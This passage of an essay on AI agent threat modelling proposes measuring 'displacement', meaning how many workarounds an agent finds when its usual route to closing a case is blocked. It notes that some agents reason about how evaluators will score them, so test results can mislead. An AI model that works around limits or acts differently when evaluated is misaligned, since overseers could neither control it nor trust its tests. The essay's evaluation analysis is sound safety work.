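For agents, the company can measure displacement instead of guessing it, by putting the assistant in a test environment, blocking its usual route to closing a case and counting the workarounds. OpenAI's later measurement on ExploitGym was roughly this kind of test. The result may not hold for an agent that reasons about how its evaluators will score it, as OpenAI's agents did, so a displacement of zero in a test doesn't justify treating the agent as harmless. A high displacement is much more informative, because it shows that the agent will look for a way round at least some defences.

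It therefore makes more sense to use adaptation alongside intent as a criterion for a threat than to replace intent with it. The company should model the clerk as a threat because he might intend harm, and the assistant because it might work around a limit, regardless of intent.

Even then, adaptation doesn't show that a stronger barrier is the right remedy. Suppose the assistant misreads a customer's email and refuses her refund, so she rewrites the email three times until the assistant interprets it correctly. A security engineer might think she is testing the company's defences and block her account. It would be better to improve the assistant so that it interprets the first email correctly, and a hazard analysis is more likely to lead to that fix.
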